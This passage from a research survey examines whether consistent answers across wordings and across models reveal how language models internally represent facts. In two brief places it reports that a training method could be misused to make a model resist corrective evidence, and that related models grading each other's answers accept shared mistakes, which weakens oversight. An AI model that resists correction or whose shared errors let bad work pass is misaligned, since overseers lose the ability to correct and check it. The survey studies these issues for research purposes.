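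Perplexity measures how familiar a text looks, not how often the fact it states appears in the training data. Merullo and colleagues counted how often pairs of names appeared in the training data and found that frequent pairs had clearer linear structure. Their result and the one about topics can both be true, because a common fact can appear in an unusual sentence.

Haller and colleagues compared perplexity with how often six-token sequences occurred in the OLMo models' public training text. Across 12 versions of the simple statements, perplexity had a correlation of −0.69 with the logarithm of these counts, so each accounts for about half of the variation in the other. The AUC also fell when they replaced perplexity with these counts.

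Translation doesn't fit the pattern, because it hardly raised perplexity for Llama 3.1 8B but lowered the AUC considerably. The model may encode the truth of French and Spanish sentences less clearly, even though it predicts their wording well. Or the translation program may have changed the meaning of some statements, much as GPT-3.5 mistranslated numbers in Ohmer and colleagues' study. Bilingual readers could help decide between these explanations by checking the translations.

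### Whether paraphrases use the same components

Even if the information is available in every wording, the model might use different components to turn it into an answer. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) look for the components behind individual answers. Like Kervadec and colleagues, they treat a model as a graph of connections between its components. A circuit is a small set of these connections that can reproduce the model's answer.

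To find one, they compare a question with a corrupted version that lacks the key clue. They estimate how much the answer would change if each connection carried what it carries for the corrupted version, and keep the connections with the largest effects. Then they test the circuit alone. If *L* measures how strongly the model or circuit favours the correct answer, the circuit's score is

$$1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{circuit}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

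Suppose *L* is 0.80 for the full model, 0.20 for the full model on the corrupted question and 0.56 for the circuit. The circuit is 0.24 below the full model, out of a gap of 0.60, so it scores 1 − 0.24/0.60 = 0.6.

Wu and Barez noticed that a circuit built from a paraphrase sometimes reproduced the answer to the original question better than the circuit built from the original wording. They therefore had GPT-4o write nine paraphrases of each MMLU question, built a circuit from each of the ten wordings, and kept the circuit that worked best on the original. With 5,000 connections, or 1.3% of those in Llama 3.2 1B, the best circuits scored 0.6 on average. Circuits built from the original wording alone needed about 200,000 connections to do as well.

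Connections that matter for one wording are often enough to answer another, which is good evidence that different wordings share components. Choosing the best of ten circuits raises the score partly by luck, but luck can't explain the whole result, because on astronomy questions the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 connections.

Wu and Barez also measured overlap directly in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They compared seven circuits, each made up of 500 of the model's 32,491 connections. All seven had 66 connections in common, whereas even two random circuits of that size would share only about eight.

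In a broader comparison, the average overlap between circuits was about 0.3, measured as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. At that overlap, two circuits of 500 connections each would share about 231.

However, the "paraphrases" in this experiment are other sentences from the same task. Comparing them is like comparing a question about Morocco's capital with one about Peru's. The overlap shows that the model uses some of the same components for similar problems, which would be true even if it stored each country's capital separately.

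The connections that differ are hard to interpret too. They might belong to separate routes, which would make the model's answer redundant in the sense defined earlier, but Wu and Barez attribute the differences to noise in their estimates and interactions between connections that their method ignores. In support of this, adding random noise to the original question's estimates also found some small circuits that worked on the astronomy questions, though paraphrases did better. A circuit that changes with the wording is therefore weak evidence that the model's route to the answer has changed.

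### Reading several answers from one hidden state

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, tested whether a linear probe can predict a model's answers to differently worded questions. They build on Marconato and colleagues' mathematical work on linear properties, which includes the theorem on paraphrases. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B a sentence by itself and recorded the model's hidden state. Separately, they asked the model a question about the sentence and recorded the probabilities of the possible answers. They then trained a linear probe to predict those probabilities from the hidden state of the sentence alone.

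In one test, the models had to identify the language of a sentence, with the question written in English, Italian, Spanish or Chinese. For Llama, only the Italian question noticeably reduced the accuracy of the predictions, by 6.7 points. For Gemma, the Italian and Spanish questions reduced it by 12.5 points on average. In the other test, the models had to judge whether a statement was true. Changing the labels from "True" and "False" to "Valid" and "Invalid" or "Yes" and "No" made little difference for Llama but a large one for Gemma, especially in its early layers.

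The hidden state in this experiment can't vary with the wording of the question, because the researchers recorded it before the model saw any question. The results therefore show that, at least in Llama, one hidden state contains enough information to predict the answers to several wordings. They don't show that hidden states stay similar when the model reads different wordings.

Valer and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each wording, so equally good predictions don't imply that one probe would work for every wording. Llama might connect "True" with one direction in the hidden state and "Valid" with another. One could check this by testing whether the probe trained on "True" and "False" also predicts the answers "Valid" and "Invalid".

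This test is too easy when a model has a default answer, because a trained probe can predict that answer without using the hidden state. For example, when Valer and colleagues asked Gemma whether sentences expressed opinions or facts, its probabilities barely varied from sentence to sentence. Valer and colleagues therefore calculate how much a model's probabilities vary before they interpret the fit. This check is useful for any study of consistent answers.

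### The right count inside and the wrong answer outside

A model can have the information it needs and still keep giving the same wrong answer. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Llama 3.2 1B had to count how often "apple" appeared in a list. It answered 8 for every list tested with 8 to 15 apples. For ten apples, it answered 8 whether spaces or commas separated the words, and it gave the same answer when the repeated word was "cat" or "the".

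Yet a trained linear probe could predict the true count almost perfectly from the hidden states, with an *R*² above 0.99 from the first layer on. This result calls for caution because the probe used only 13 prompts, with 3 to 15 repetitions each. Every extra apple also makes the prompt longer, so the probe may have detected prompt length rather than a count that the model could use.

The paper traces the wrong answer by multiplying intermediate hidden states by the final matrix *U*, which shows which number would rank first if the model had to answer at that layer. For every tested list with 8 to 15 apples, the top number changes from 12 to 8 after the small network in layer 14. The paper concludes that this small network receives the same input whatever the length of the list.

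But the trained probe can predict the count at that layer, so the hidden states must differ between lists even though their top-ranked number is the same. The count may lie in directions that hardly affect the ranking of the numbers, so one way of reading a hidden state can find information that another misses.

Removing the small network did not make the model give the correct count. It still answered 8 for lists of 9, 10 and 11 apples, and it answered 16 for lists of 12 and 15. At least part of the default must therefore come from elsewhere in the model.

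The larger Llama 3.2 3B provides better evidence that the count was present. For lists of ten or more apples, it tended to answer 14. The researcher replaced the output of the small network in layer 26 with its average output for lists of different words. The model then answered correctly for lists of 8, 9 and 11 apples, and was off by one for lists of 10, 12 and 15.

According to the paper, the default "survives most surface rewordings", but its data on the 3B model don't support this. For ten apples, five versions of the instruction produced 14, 10, 8, 10 and 8, so the default of 14 appeared only once. A behavioural test that reworded the question would therefore have detected a problem in the 3B model. In the 1B model, varying the list length reveals the default more easily.

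When the prompt asked the 3B model to "tally" the apples, the top number was 8 both before and after the small network in layer 26, but the model's final answer was 10, which was correct. The top number at one layer can therefore be wrong when the answer is right, the reverse of the case in the previous section.

### Training a model to be consistent

Developers can also train for consistency directly. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are two wordings of a question, they can penalise either of these during training:

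$$D\big(p(\cdot \mid x_1),\ p(\cdot \mid x_2)\big) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\|_2^2$$

The penalty on the left is the KL divergence between the output distributions. Reducing it makes the answers more alike, but the identifiability results suggest that the hidden states can still differ widely. The penalty on the right makes the hidden states *h* at a chosen layer more similar. That similarity would come from the training objective, so finding it afterwards would tell us little about how models normally store facts.

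Neither penalty requires the answers to be correct. A model could reduce both to zero by producing the same hidden state and the same word for every question. Elazar and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they trained BERT for consistency alone and it became more consistent but less accurate.

More recent methods have similar risks. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) introduces Structure-Aware Training, which makes a model's beliefs less brittle when the context changes. According to the paper, someone could misuse this training to reinforce incorrect information or make a model resist evidence that corrects it. Someone questioning a closed model usually can't tell whether its developer used a method like this, so consistent answers may reflect a training objective more than how the model learned the fact.

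### Using hidden states to choose between answers

If the same answer can come from different internal states, knowing how similar those states are might help to predict whether the answer is right. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation*, tested this on multiple-choice questions. They generated 6 or 12 responses to each question, in which the model reasoned step by step before choosing an option. Then they grouped the responses by their final answer and gave each answer *a* a score:

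$$V_a = \lambda \cdot \text{consistency}_a + (1-\lambda)\cdot\text{frequency}_a$$

The frequency is the share of responses that gave the answer. The consistency is the average cosine similarity between the model's hidden states in those responses, taken just before it gave that answer. The weight λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose that seven of twelve responses choose Casablanca and five choose Rabat. A majority vote picks Casablanca. But if the hidden states have an average similarity of 0.70 for Casablanca and 0.95 for Rabat, and λ is 0.5, Casablanca scores 0.64 and Rabat scores 0.68, so the method picks Rabat.

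Jiang and colleagues compared this with a majority vote and with a version that measured the similarity of the responses' text instead of their hidden states. They also tried comparing sparse autoencoder features. The table shows the accuracy of the majority vote, in per cent, and the gains from each method in percentage points:

| Model | Majority vote | Text | Hidden states | Autoencoder features |
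|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9 | +1.06 | +1.84 | +1.73 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 44.7 | +0.84 | +0.89 | +1.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48.6 | +1.07 | +1.32 | +1.40 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 52.3 | +0.55 | +0.76 | +0.89 |

Hidden states helped every model, but the text provided most of the same gain. Their advantage over text ranged from 0.05 points for Gemma 2 2B to 0.78 for Llama 3.1 8B. Jiang and colleagues used half the data to tune λ for each method and to choose the best layer for the methods that use internal states. They tested on the other half. The probability the model assigns to its chosen option might provide the same information, but none of these methods uses it.

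The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of rewording a question, because the prompts differed only in how they told the model to reason, with instructions such as "Briefly justify your reasoning process". The accuracy figures also cover only questions that received more than one answer. If every response is "Rabat", the method has no other answer to choose. The similarity of the hidden states might still indicate how far to trust a unanimous answer, but that would need a separate test.

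### Four combinations of answers and internal states

These experiments give at least a partial example of every combination of stable or unstable answers with stable or unstable internal states. None of them measured activation density, and "stable" means different things in different cells of the table below. For the statements, it means that true and false ones remained easy to separate across a whole dataset, though individual judgements could still have changed.

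The inference about Morocco depends on stable answers coming with stable internal states, and there is surprisingly little evidence that they do. The best example comes from the counting study, in which two Qwen2.5 models counted ten apples correctly whether spaces or commas separated the items. A probe could also predict the count from the models' hidden states, but the researcher trained it only on lists separated by spaces.

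The researchers chose their questions and alterations to expose particular effects, so the table can't show how common each combination is. One would need the relative frequency of the two cells in the top row to judge how often a consistent answer has a stable internal basis.

| | Internal states stable | Internal states unstable |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers stable** | Qwen2.5 3B and 7B count ten apples correctly in two formats, and a trained probe can predict the count. | Llama 3.1 70B judges altered statements fairly well, but trained probes separate true from false much less well. Llama 3.2 1B answers 8 for lists of different lengths, although its hidden states differ. |
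| **Answers unstable** | Negation makes the models' judgements less reliable, but new trained probes still separate true from false. | Unfamiliar wording makes both the judgements of Llama 3.1 8B and the trained probes less accurate. |

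## What does agreement between models add?

In the Morocco example, Models B and C also answer "Rabat" to every wording. One model's consistency is weak evidence about its internals, but consistency across several models can add up to strong evidence if the models are independent enough.

### The arithmetic of several witnesses

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering all ten wordings alike if it represents Morocco densely, and a 40% chance if it does not. (These numbers are invented.) Consistent answers are then 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 times as likely if the representation is dense. Multiplying the initial odds by this likelihood ratio gives the new odds. Someone who was 20% confident that the representation is dense, or at odds of 1 to 4, would become 36% confident after seeing consistent answers.

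Agreement between models seems so persuasive because the likelihood ratios of independent models multiply. If five such models all answer consistently, the combined ratio is 2.25<sup>5</sup> ≈ 58, which raises 20% confidence to 94%.

The multiplication has a hidden premise, which is that the models are independent witnesses. Once we know whether the representations are dense, one model's answers must tell us nothing more about another's. Five newspapers that reprint the same agency report are not five witnesses. If every pair of *n* witnesses has a correlation of *r*, a common estimate of how many independent ones they are worth is

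$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

This formula is exact for the precision of an average of equally correlated measurements. For likelihood ratios it is only a rule of thumb. With a correlation of 0.6, five models count as about 1.5, and the ratio falls from 58 to about 3:

| Models that agree | Ratio if independent | Effective number at *r* = 0.6 | Ratio at *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
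| 1 | 2.25 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 58 | 1.47 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 11 million | 1.61 | 3.7 |

The exact ratio depends on how the models are correlated. If all five share a single outcome 60% of the time and are independent otherwise, the ratio is 3.2. By the rule of thumb, the ratio could not exceed 3.9, however many models there were.

The calculation also treats density as one fact about all five models, but each model has its own representation of Morocco. If the density of Model B's representation were unrelated to the density of Model A's, B's answers would be evidence only about B, and the ratio for A would stay at 2.25 however many other models agreed. B's answers are evidence about A only if the two representations are similar in density, and they are separate evidence only if the models don't also agree for some other reason. Both conditions could hold. But the most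 obvious reason for two models to have similar representations is that they learned from similar text, which could also give them the same answers even if their representations differed in density.

### Shared mistakes

Agreement on correct answers is weak evidence of dependence, because accurate models must often agree even if they are independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM (71 models) and one run by Hugging Face (349 models). On HELM, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

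Some agreement happens by chance, so an agreement rate of 60% does not mean a correlation of 0.6. The usual correction for chance reduces the two rates to 0.40 and 0.34. With those values in the formula, five models count as about two independent ones, and the likelihood ratio is around 5. This is a rough guide at best, because choosing the same wrong option is different from being consistent on the same questions.

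Random choice is also a low baseline for agreement, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. Even models with nothing in common might name Casablanca as Morocco's capital, because it is the largest city. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it was attractive. All 15 models failed together on 1.6% of the questions. The best model failed on 9.5%. If errors were independent and the other 14 models were right only half the time, all 15 would fail together on about one question in 170,000. A majority vote of the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best model alone (90.5%).

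*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy and uses the models' probabilities for each option. It corrects for chance in the usual way, but defines observed and expected agreement differently. Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer when each draws from its own probabilities, averaged over questions. Expected agreement is the same probability for two independent models that have the same average probabilities of being right as the real pair and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. For two models that each give the correct one of four options 80% on average, the expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3 = 0.65. If they actually agree 75% of the time, the corrected score is 0.28.

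Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. On HELM, their regression predicts that two models one standard deviation above average in accuracy will agree on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models. Coming from the same company adds only 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy adds 5 points, a shared company adds 7, and a shared architecture adds 8.

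An outsider can't always tell which models are related. On HELM, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Shared mistakes also affect studies in which one model grades another's answers, because a grader that makes the same mistake will mark it as correct. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the test, Llama was 51% accurate and Qwen2.5 7B was 41% accurate.

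### Agreement without a right answer

Models also agree on questions that have no single correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts and collected 50 responses to each prompt from every model, with enough randomness for the responses to vary. They turned the responses into vectors and measured their cosine similarity. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly described it as a river, and less often as a weaver. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o even used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

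Randomly paired responses from the whole collection had a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2. Jiang, Chai and colleagues caution that this range only gives a sense of the scale. Two responses to the same prompt share a subject, which would raise their similarity even if the writers had nothing else in common.

They also tested paraphrases of 30 of the prompts. GPT-4.1 wrote four for each prompt, and 42 models gave 20 responses to every version. The average similarity was 0.82 among responses to the same wording and 0.78 between responses to the original and to its paraphrases. These averages appear to compare each model's responses only with its own, so they measure consistency within models.

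Together, these results come close to a counterexample to the inference about Morocco. Responses are similar across wordings and across models, but there is no fact about the right metaphor for time that the models could all have stored. They may all represent the link between time and rivers densely. But the metaphor is also very common in writing, and post-training may favour safe, familiar phrases, so the responses alone don't show why the models agree.

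### Where the dependence comes from

Models can agree because they learned from the same text. Developers train them on much of the same public web, so several models can pick up a mistake that many pages repeat.

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, is another source of agreement. The trained model picks up the other model's answers, including wrong ones. Something similar can happen by accident when training data includes web pages with chatbot text. Post-training can also make models alike if companies reward similar qualities in an answer, such as caution or a particular tone.

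Researchers have not yet determined how much each source contributes. Jiang, Chai and colleagues mention shared data and contamination with model-written text as possible explanations, but leave the question to future work. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to avoid the effects of distillation, although this does not exclude distillation across companies. They still found that mistakes became more similar as the models became more accurate. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests post-training plays some part. A preliminary analysis also suggested that using an architecture other than the transformer may not be enough to make a model's mistakes different.

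Each source of agreement should produce different evidence. If models agree because they share training text, the agreement should already be present before post-training, and a search of that text should find the shared mistake. If the agreement comes from post-training, it should increase between the base model and the assistant. A distilled model should share even its teacher's unusual mistakes that appear on no web page.

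### Do models converge on the same representation?

Models might agree because they have come to represent the world in similar ways. If so, the dependence that has so far looked like a flaw in the evidence would itself be evidence about their internals. Goel and colleagues cite earlier research on image classifiers, which argued that models with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes. Inferring similar mechanisms from similar mistakes is less secure, because Nielsen and colleagues proved that models with nearly identical output distributions can have very different representations.

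The best-known argument for convergence is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed in 2024 and named after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations approach a shared statistical model, even if some learn from text and others from images, because their data comes from the same world.

Huh and colleagues' main measure is the share of nearest neighbours that two models have in common, which Schiekiera and colleagues also calculated. Huh and colleagues gave captions to a language model and the matching images to a vision model. With 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, two unrelated models would score about 0.01. They found that more capable language models had higher scores. But when they used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items,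 they saw only "a very weak trend", as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons larger models can score higher on similarity measures without being more alike. CKA gives a positive score even to unrelated random vectors, and that score rises with the number of coordinates. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper models have more chances of a high score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while two 80-layer models have 6,400.

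To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and repeated the search many times. They set a threshold at the score that only 5% of the shuffled searches exceeded, then rescaled the scores so that the threshold became 0 and a score of 1 stayed at 1. For example, if the real score is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.25, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.20.

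They applied this to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model. The correlation between the CKA score and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the shared-neighbours score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other but not on how close those items are, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

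*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) agrees about distances but argues that the convergence is not only local. The researchers connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links (a minimum spanning tree) and counted the links that two models shared. More capable models shared more links, even after the same correction. The researchers then gave less credit for a shared neighbour or link if the two models disagreed about the distance. The trend weakened as they made this requirement stricter.

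*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) limits the hypothesis further. It reports that agreement between language and vision models on a small, fixed number of neighbours drops as the collection grows from 1,024 items to millions, and that the trend for stronger language models levels off. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that the hypothesis may count spurious correlations as genuine representation unless it has a better account of what fixes a representation's content.

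The evidence for convergence is better between language models, which is the comparison that matters for Models A, B and C. The neighbour agreement that dropped in *Back into Plato's Cave* stayed stable when both models handled the same kind of data. In Schiekiera and colleagues' study of word meanings, a model's hidden-state similarities correlated on average at 0.74 with those of seven other models. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) fitted affine maps (linear maps plus a constant shift) from one model's final hidden states to another's. The second model's classifier still worked well on the translated states, and in some cases its output layer could generate text from them. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes research in which sparse autoencoders found closely matching features in different language models.

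### Similar representations and density

None of these studies compares how densely different models represent the same concept. Activation density and redundancy can't be inferred from their measures, or from the similarity maps of word meanings. An affine map from one model's hidden states to another's doesn't show that both are equally dense, because such a map can connect a dense set with a sparse one. Matching autoencoder features show that two models have similar features, but not that the same number are active when the models process a question about Morocco.

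Counting shared neighbours also misses neighbourhood density because it leaves distances unconstrained, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes. Small differences in distance can change the density a lot. In a space with an intrinsic dimension of 14, as in the middle of Llama 3 8B, moving the farthest of an item's ten neighbours 10% further away multiplies the volume of the ball around the item by 1.1<sup>14</sup> ≈ 3.8. Two models could therefore agree on all ten neighbours of a question about Rabat, and nearly agree on the distances, even though the neighbourhood is almost four times as dense in one model as in the other.

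Convergence would therefore help the inference less than it seems to. If models also converged on density, a researcher who measured it in Models B and C would have some reason to expect the same in Model A. But the evidence would come from the measurement, and counting how many models answer "Rabat" would add little to it. The more alike the models are, the less independent evidence each additional model's answer provides.

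### What agreement and disagreement can show

Agreement between models is better evidence about what they have in common than about how any one of them represents a concept. If five models answer "Rabat" to every wording of a question about Morocco's capital, the simplest explanation is that the answer is true and widely available in text. This conclusion about data coverage is fairly safe for facts that a model could hardly guess. If all five answered "Casablanca", they might have learned a common mistake, inherited it from one another or made the same tempting guess. Asking about an invented country would again help detect a shared default.

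Disagreement between models is also informative. If Model A always answers "Rabat" and Model B always answers "Marrakesh", they have different default answers. Disagreement is especially useful when both models were trained on the same public text. If only one of them is consistent, the cause can't be data coverage, so it must be something else, such as model size or training method.

However, the cause may be post-training rather than representation. One company may train its assistant to commit to an answer, and another may train its assistant to express doubt or mention that Casablanca is larger. Two assistants built from the same raw model could then answer differently even though they store the fact in much the same way.

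### Finding more independent models

Models are likely to be more independent of each other if they come from different developers and were trained on different text, mainly in different languages. A model trained mostly on Arabic text and one trained mostly on Chinese text would have fewer pages in common than two English ones, but they might still share translated encyclopedia articles or text written by the same chatbot. Choosing models from different companies is not enough, because accurate models make similar mistakes. Less accurate models make more varied mistakes, but each one's answers are also weaker evidence.

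It is better to estimate how dependent the models are than to assume they are independent. A researcher could ask all the models multiple-choice questions about the capitals of less familiar countries and count how often each pair chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Goel and colleagues' measure also works for closed models that return only text, if the researcher treats the chosen option as having a probability of 1. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) used correlations between errors to sort models into families. A researcher could then count each family as roughly one independent source. If Models A and B made nearly the same mistakes and Model C made different ones, the three models would count as two sources, and the likelihood ratio would be about 5 instead of 11.

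Shared errors are still only a proxy for the correlation the formula requires, which is between the models' consistency. A researcher could estimate that correlation more directly by recording, for several hundred questions, whether each model gives the same answer to every wording, then correlating the results between models. But two models could be consistent on the same questions either because they represent the same concepts densely or because they learned the same sentences. The likelihood ratio requires the correlation that remains when density is held fixed, which can't be done without measuring density in the hidden states.

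## What would validate the inference?

Someone who infers density from consistent answers is using consistency to measure density. Psychologists have worked on a similar problem since the 1950s. They can't observe anxiety directly, so they need other ways to tell whether a questionnaire measures it.

### Construct validity

A construct is a property that researchers can measure only indirectly, and a test has construct validity if it measures the intended construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this idea to the capabilities of language models. Density is easier to study than most constructs. Once researchers have defined it, they can calculate it from the hidden states of Models B and C, though they can measure it only indirectly in Model A.

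If questions with more consistent answers also had denser hidden states, that would be convergent evidence, meaning that two measures of the same thing agree. Discriminant evidence requires consistency to agree less well with measures of other things than with density. If consistency had a correlation of 0.40 with density and 0.55 with the frequency of the fact in the training text, it would be a better measure of frequency than of density.

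Researchers can also test whether a score separates known groups, which are groups that other evidence shows to differ in what the score is meant to measure. For example, a questionnaire about fear of heights should separate mountaineers from people who avoid balconies. For a consistency score, the known groups would be models or facts that researchers have deliberately made to differ in density.

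Agreement between methods can be misleading on its own. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) used three methods to score six facets of personality, such as respectfulness, in language models that play the part of users. In 99% of 360 tests, two methods gave significantly correlated scores for the same facet, with an average correlation of 0.73. But the criteria it applied, from a 1959 paper by the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, also require that correlation to be higher than the correlations between different facets, whether those are scored by different methods or by the same one. Only 68% of the tests met all the criteria.

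Such failures are common in research on language models. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks that found widespread problems with basic construct validity. *AI Assisted Economics Measurement From Survey* (2026) describes validation as continued testing, so a measure that passes once still needs to be tested.

### Is the internal standard sound?

Checking consistency against hidden states assumes that researchers can read the hidden states correctly. Many researchers describe a model's concepts in terms of autoencoder features, so these features are an obvious candidate for the standard to check against.

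Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* tests whether autoencoder features match what changes a model's behaviour. In steering, a researcher adds a vector to the hidden states to push the model towards a concept, for instance to make it write about bridges. If the vector encodes the concept, the feature for that concept should be prominent when one breaks the vector down into features.

Shukla tried this for 950 concepts, using four steering methods at five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The expected feature was among the top 20 for at most 0.4% of the concepts, or about four. Picking 20 features at random from a dictionary of 16,384 would include the right one 0.12% of the time. None of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. The vectors with the largest effects on behaviour, which came from gradient training, were almost at right angles to the features for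 their concepts. Other vectors seemed to match some features, mainly ones for formatting and syntax.

This result could mean that steering works without using the model's representation of the concept. It could also mean that the autoencoder lacks the right feature or has the wrong label for it. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) notes that ordinary sparse autoencoders may have no guarantee of identifiability.

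*On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* proves that many different steering vectors can have the same effect on behaviour. In its experiments, vectors kept 95–100% of their original effect after orthogonal perturbations. If one can change a vector this much with so little change in its effect, its breakdown into features is partly arbitrary. Shukla's test is therefore strong evidence that successful steering does not identify a feature, but weaker evidence about whether the features are real. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) claims that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines at steering.

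A small change in wording can also change which features are active. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, gave models a sentence followed by "The previous sentence is about" and recorded the most active features at the last token. They then searched for the single token replacement that would disturb these features most. After the replacement, only about 20–30% of the original top features remained.

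The disturbance mostly affected the autoencoder's description of the hidden states. Probes trained to detect broad properties from the same hidden states, such as whether a request was harmful, missed at most 4.5 percentage points more cases than before.

A second test by Li, Srinivas and colleagues is more relevant, because nobody asking about Morocco would choose words to cause such damage. They had a language model write 50 versions of each sentence, each with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, 66–73% of the top features stayed the same, depending on the model and autoencoder. The few features they tracked individually, including the most active ones, never switched off.

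A study based on features should therefore use the strongest ones and average over many wordings. The overlap figures don't show whether feature density is stable, because they compare lists of top features that are the same length. If 30 of a question's 100 active features are replaced by 30 others, the overlap falls to 70% but the number of active features stays at 100.

Even without autoencoders, researchers have to choose between internal quantities that behave differently. Function vectors are extracted from attention heads and cause a model to perform a task. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports that a concept's function vector from open-ended questions is nearly at right angles to its function vector from multiple-choice questions. The paper also identifies more stable "concept vectors", which come from a largely different set of heads. The components that most strongly drive an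 answer may therefore not be the ones that stay the same across formats, so researchers studying density have to specify which they measure.

### Internal findings need behavioural tests too

Friedman and Duede would object to using hidden states as the standard, since they think behaviour has to be studied first. They borrow an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense objects through an electric field and adjust it when another fish's field interferes. Researchers had studied this response with signals that covered the whole fish. They realised that prey produce narrow signals only after watching the fish hunt. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

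Researchers sometimes change a language model's hidden states to correct its reasoning, and judge the change by whether the answers improve. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) also tests such changes on rules the model already handled well, and finds that they often push it towards one label regardless of the question. A change that makes the model answer "true" more often will seem to repair its reasoning if most statements in the test are true.

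The internal measure can be wrong too, as the objection says, but comparing it with consistency can still be useful. Researchers can treat both consistency and measured density as fallible and test the reliability of each. They would also need what Friedman and Duede, following the philosopher Deborah Mayo, call a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. The ten questions about Morocco are not a severe test. In the previous section's invented example, a model without a dense representation still passed 40% of the time, which gave a likelihood ratio of 2.25. If such a model passed only 2% of the time, the ratio would be 45.

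### Fixing the measures in advance

The study should begin with one sense of density, a formula for it, and a prediction. For activation density, researchers might commit to the Top-10% Energy of the last token's hidden state, two thirds of the way through the network, and predict lower values for questions with more consistent answers. (Lower energy in the top coordinates means higher density.)

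Researchers who don't commit to a measure and a layer in advance are likely to find a significant result by chance. Five measures at 32 layers allow 160 tests, and about eight would be significant at the 5% level even if density and consistency were unrelated. Researchers who don't know which layer to use can search for it on a third of the questions and run the test on the rest.

They then need several hundred questions, each with about 20 reformulations. They would use ten to collect answers and the other ten to measure hidden states. If both measurements used the same wordings, one odd phrase could lower both density and consistency and make them seem related. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) similarly used separate questions for its two measurements so that shared content could not create the correlation.

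The next step is to check that the consistency score is reliable. Researchers split the ten answer wordings into two halves of five at random, with a similar mix of paraphrases, translations and reversals in each. They calculate each question's consistency in both halves and correlate the two sets of scores. If the correlation between halves is *r*, the usual estimate of the full score's reliability is

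$$\text{reliability} = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

A correlation of *r* = 0.6 between the two halves gives a reliability of 0.75. A single split can produce a high correlation by chance, so it is better to average over many splits, as *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) did for human ratings of models' behaviour. The density measure needs the same check across its ten wordings.

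If the questions are so easy that a model answers each one the same way however it is worded, the consistency scores won't vary and can't correlate with anything. Questions about less familiar places should produce a wider range of scores than questions about the capitals of major countries.

Before looking at the main result, researchers should also decide how reliable a measure must be. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) set such a threshold for order reliability and later added a check on negation. For measures of consistency, the requirements could include the questions about true and false capitals, which expose a model that always says "yes".

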